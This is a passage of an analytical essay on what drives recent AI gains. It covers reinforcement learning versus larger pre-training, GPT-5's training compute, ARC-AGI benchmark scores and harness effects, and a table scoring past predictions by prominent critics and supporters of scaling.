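4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.

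In one widely used version, the size of the adjustment depends on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Without showing the model a solution, training strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common, such as checking a result or giving up on a bad approach.

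If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves the problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, compared with 0.8% for a model that solves it one time in a thousand. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a pre-trained model that already succeeds occasionally.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results from a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained further using only reinforcement learning, without example solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its size stayed the same, so the gain did not come from making it larger.

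However, size probably did help the training to work. When DeepSeek applied the method to a model with 32 billion parameters, the model reached only 47.0%. It reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions written by the large model, which was about twenty times its size. The higher score is therefore not evidence that a small model is enough by itself.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. A group at Tsinghua University reported in April 2025 that pre-trained models, given enough attempts, could solve at least as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). On this view, pre-training supplied the ability and reinforcement learning made it reliable. Researchers at Nvidia replied the next month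 that longer reinforcement learning produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

The Tsinghua result helps supporters of scaling, but less than it may seem to, because a claim about performance depends mostly on reliability. A student who gets one answer in a hundred right and can't tell which one has not learned the subject.

Larger pre-training helped very little with abstract puzzles. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released four years later, scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason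 at length, scored 76%.

OpenAI included public ARC puzzles in o3's training, so practice with the format may explain some of the jump. But the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs these tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the latest models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. A very small network can also do fairly well. ARC Prize (2025) describes one with 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3, that solved 45% of a set of these puzzles. It can't do much else, but it shows that these puzzles don't require a large model.

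ARC Prize concluded at the end of 2025 that AI could reliably take over work if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and the task gave feedback that a program could verify. That fits the successes in mathematics and programming. ARC Prize adds that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way, but this exaggerates a difference of degree. In a 1982 study by the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox, most students could work out which cards to turn over to check a rule about the drinking age, but almost none could do it for an equivalent rule about letters and numbers.

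### A better model from a smaller training run

GPT-5 is the best-known sign that a model can improve without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

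Epoch's explanation is that further training had become a more efficient way to use extra computation than pre-training. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for everything after it. If pre-training takes 100 units and further training takes 1, tripling pre-training raises the total from 101 to 301 units, while tripling further training raises it only to 103. According to Epoch, the new reasoning methods made tripling further training at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

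Further training can't keep tripling without using a lot of computation. After four triplings it uses 81 units, and a fifth would require more computation than the original pre-training. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5. A company can also use a larger model to write training material for a smaller one, as DeepSeek did. It is unclear whether the computation used to train the larger model should count towards the smaller one's total.

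Larger pre-training still worked. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, compared GPT-4.5 with what its size should have delivered. The standard was the eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They were trained by nearly the same method, so their scores show how much extra pre-training helps. By that standard, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as ten times the pre-training computation would predict. It disappointed people because other methods had become much cheaper. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and regarded this as a disaster.

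GPT-5 counts against the claim that a better model must be a larger one, but it is weak evidence that size no longer matters. Reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of computation, and some supporters call it scaling too. But it trains the network for a different goal, so it isn't scaling in the sense of building a larger text predictor. Most critics had recommended adding an inference engine, symbols or a separate memory, and reinforcement learning added none of these.

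### Games without instructions

The fastest recent gain came on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to resist both practice and memorised knowledge. It consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. The games use no words or familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

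The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level it is

(human baseline / player's actions)²

where the baseline comes from a middling performer among the people who completed the level. The formula lets a player be at most 1.15 times as efficient as the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

Suppose that an AI system completes the first three levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Each completed level earns (1/2)² = 25%, so its score for the game is

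(1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%.

A system that completes all five levels at the same pace scores only 25%, so low scores are possible even with a fair amount of successful play.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games reflects how ARC Prize chose them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two completed. Every game is therefore possible for an untrained person, but many people fail some of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, though it based the estimate on ARC Prize's published records.

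| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness | Developer's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, easier public games | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### How much the model gained and how much the harness

The 0.50% score in March reflected a failure to find good strategies, not an inability to see the screen or press the keys. ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 with a software harness that other researchers had written with some of the public games in mind. The harness raised the model's score on one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The model could carry out a good strategy that people had built into the harness, but that strategy didn't carry over to a different game.

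ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from the spring went wrong. They often identified what a key did but not why it mattered. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, an old arcade game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. It kept this interpretation in the second level, where it needed to push objects and match shapes, and never recovered.

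OpenAI then found that the test's software caused part of the problem. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and some brief notes. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before. Its weights were the same, so the earlier score had underestimated what it could do.

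ARC Prize replied that its setup treats every company's model alike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize and OpenAI also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that put the model at a disadvantage. Opus 5's lead over Sol in July therefore may not mean it was the better model. Anthropic's progress is clearer, since its scores rose from 0.18% with Opus 4.7 in the spring to 30.16% with Opus 5.

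ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both kinds of run for Astra. In the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%. This 55-point rise is the best measure of how much the model itself improved. With a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. The additional 37 points depend on this second harness. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage did too.

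The Next Web also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off, 34 points higher than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Switching reasoning off should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably comes from keeping a usable record of the game.

The second harness did not solve the games for the model, since it contains no strategy for them, unlike the one that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1%. It gives the model something similar to the human testers' ability to remember what they had thought a minute earlier, so 99.9% is arguably the fairer figure for comparing its performance with people's. The 62.7% is more informative about what Astra can do when it has to choose its own notes, and people also have to choose what to remember.

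Astra used actions more efficiently than the typical successful player, but it cost much more. With maximum reasoning and its own context management, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed.

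Astra's notes are relevant to the dispute over symbols. It recorded the games in its own compact notation, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and wrote down the rules it had inferred. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including one that searched a maze for a path and another that predicted how guards would move. Tenenbaum argued that good reasoning needs small models built for the problem at hand. Astra seems to have built something like these models without an engineer designing them for the games.

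Later models have done as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all dated November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 suggests that it includes runs with the developers' own context management.

Some smaller models scored near zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55%, although Inkling solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles. Size may matter for learning an unfamiliar game, but the low scores could also reflect differences in harness or further training. The list doesn't show which explanation is right.

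A contest for open models offers a little more evidence for the scaling side. The team that won the first prize used a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team credited its progress to better pre-trained models and their ability to use images. The team's hand-designed tools made the results worse, as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would predict.

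Developers may also have trained their models for the test. ARC Prize suspected this with its earlier puzzles because Gemini 3 used their standard colour numbering without being told it. A company could also train a model on thousands of invented games resembling ARC-AGI-3. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful. No published evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can't rule it out. ARC Prize says that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world, and that a perfect score does not prove AGI.

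### What probably produced each gain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to major investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation went into the model, so nobody outside the company can check Epoch's forecast about GPT-6. It is possible to estimate roughly what caused a model's improvement when its developer has published more, or when one change stands out.

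| Ability | Main source of the gain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and fluent prose | Larger pre-training | High. It appeared in models that had little or no further training |
| General knowledge | Larger pre-training | Fairly high. Further training uses far fewer facts |
| Contest mathematics and programming | Further training | Fairly high. DeepSeek tested the same model before and after, but the method needs a good pre-trained model |
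| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Further training and longer reasoning | Fairly high. Models without them still do poorly |
| Admitting ignorance | Further training | Moderate. OpenAI's two models differed in other ways too |
| Recalling earlier conversations | Added part (stored notes) | High. The weights don't change |
| Children's picture puzzles | Unclear; perhaps an added part (image programs) | Low. The developers also changed the models |
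| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | Undisclosed training, with help from context management | High that both mattered, low on which kind of training |

"Main source" is a simplification because the causes depend on one another, so a gain can't always be credited to just one of them. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning worked better on the larger model, and Astra gained more points from context management than Sol did, although on different games.

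A better experiment would be to train models of several sizes, give each several amounts of reinforcement learning, and test every combination with and without added software. If enough further training let the small models catch up, size would matter less than supporters of scaling think. If more reinforcement learning helped only the large models, supporters would have a strong case that scale is a prerequisite. Only a few companies can afford to run this with models the size of today's best systems, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

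### Who predicted what

People on both sides made dated predictions before they knew the outcome.

| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun: no model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. GPT-4 could answer this the next year |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress in general, which sped up |
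| December 2022 | Marcus: GPT-4 will still invent facts and reason unreliably | Right |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize: AI will need more actions than people even in games it can solve | Wrong within months |
| May 2020 | Gwern: networks will keep gaining abilities as data and computation grow | Right about the abilities, uncertain about the cause |
| August 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: in two or three years, an hour's chat with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | Roughly right, though Jones and Bergen's judges had only five minutes |
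| April 2024 | Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Wrong. The best models then still lost to six-year-olds on picture puzzles |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the industry. Google put its own share at nearly half that October |

By this count, critics were wrong three times out of four and supporters of scaling twice. These are well-known predictions, not a representative sample, so the totals are weak evidence of who forecasts better. Critics tended to go wrong when they named a particular task that models would never do, and supporters when they named an early date.

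Predicting that models will fail at a specific task is risky partly because developers can then work on that task. LeCun's example also became famous, so later training text probably contained both his question and its answer. His wider argument, that text teaches too little about the physical world, has held up better. In 2025, language models with vision were still close to chance at spotting impossible events in realistic films. Marcus's prediction about invented facts also held beyond GPT-4, since OpenAI's o4-mini still got most short factual questions wrong in 2025.

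Some claims are too vague to score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman's suggestion that people may one day see the Astra model as the arrival of AGI. Without a definition of AGI, no future result could show that he was wrong.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a more precise bet at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The terms don't require the winning systems to be language models or to have become capable through scale, so the result will be better evidence of what AI can do by then than of which side was right about how to build it.
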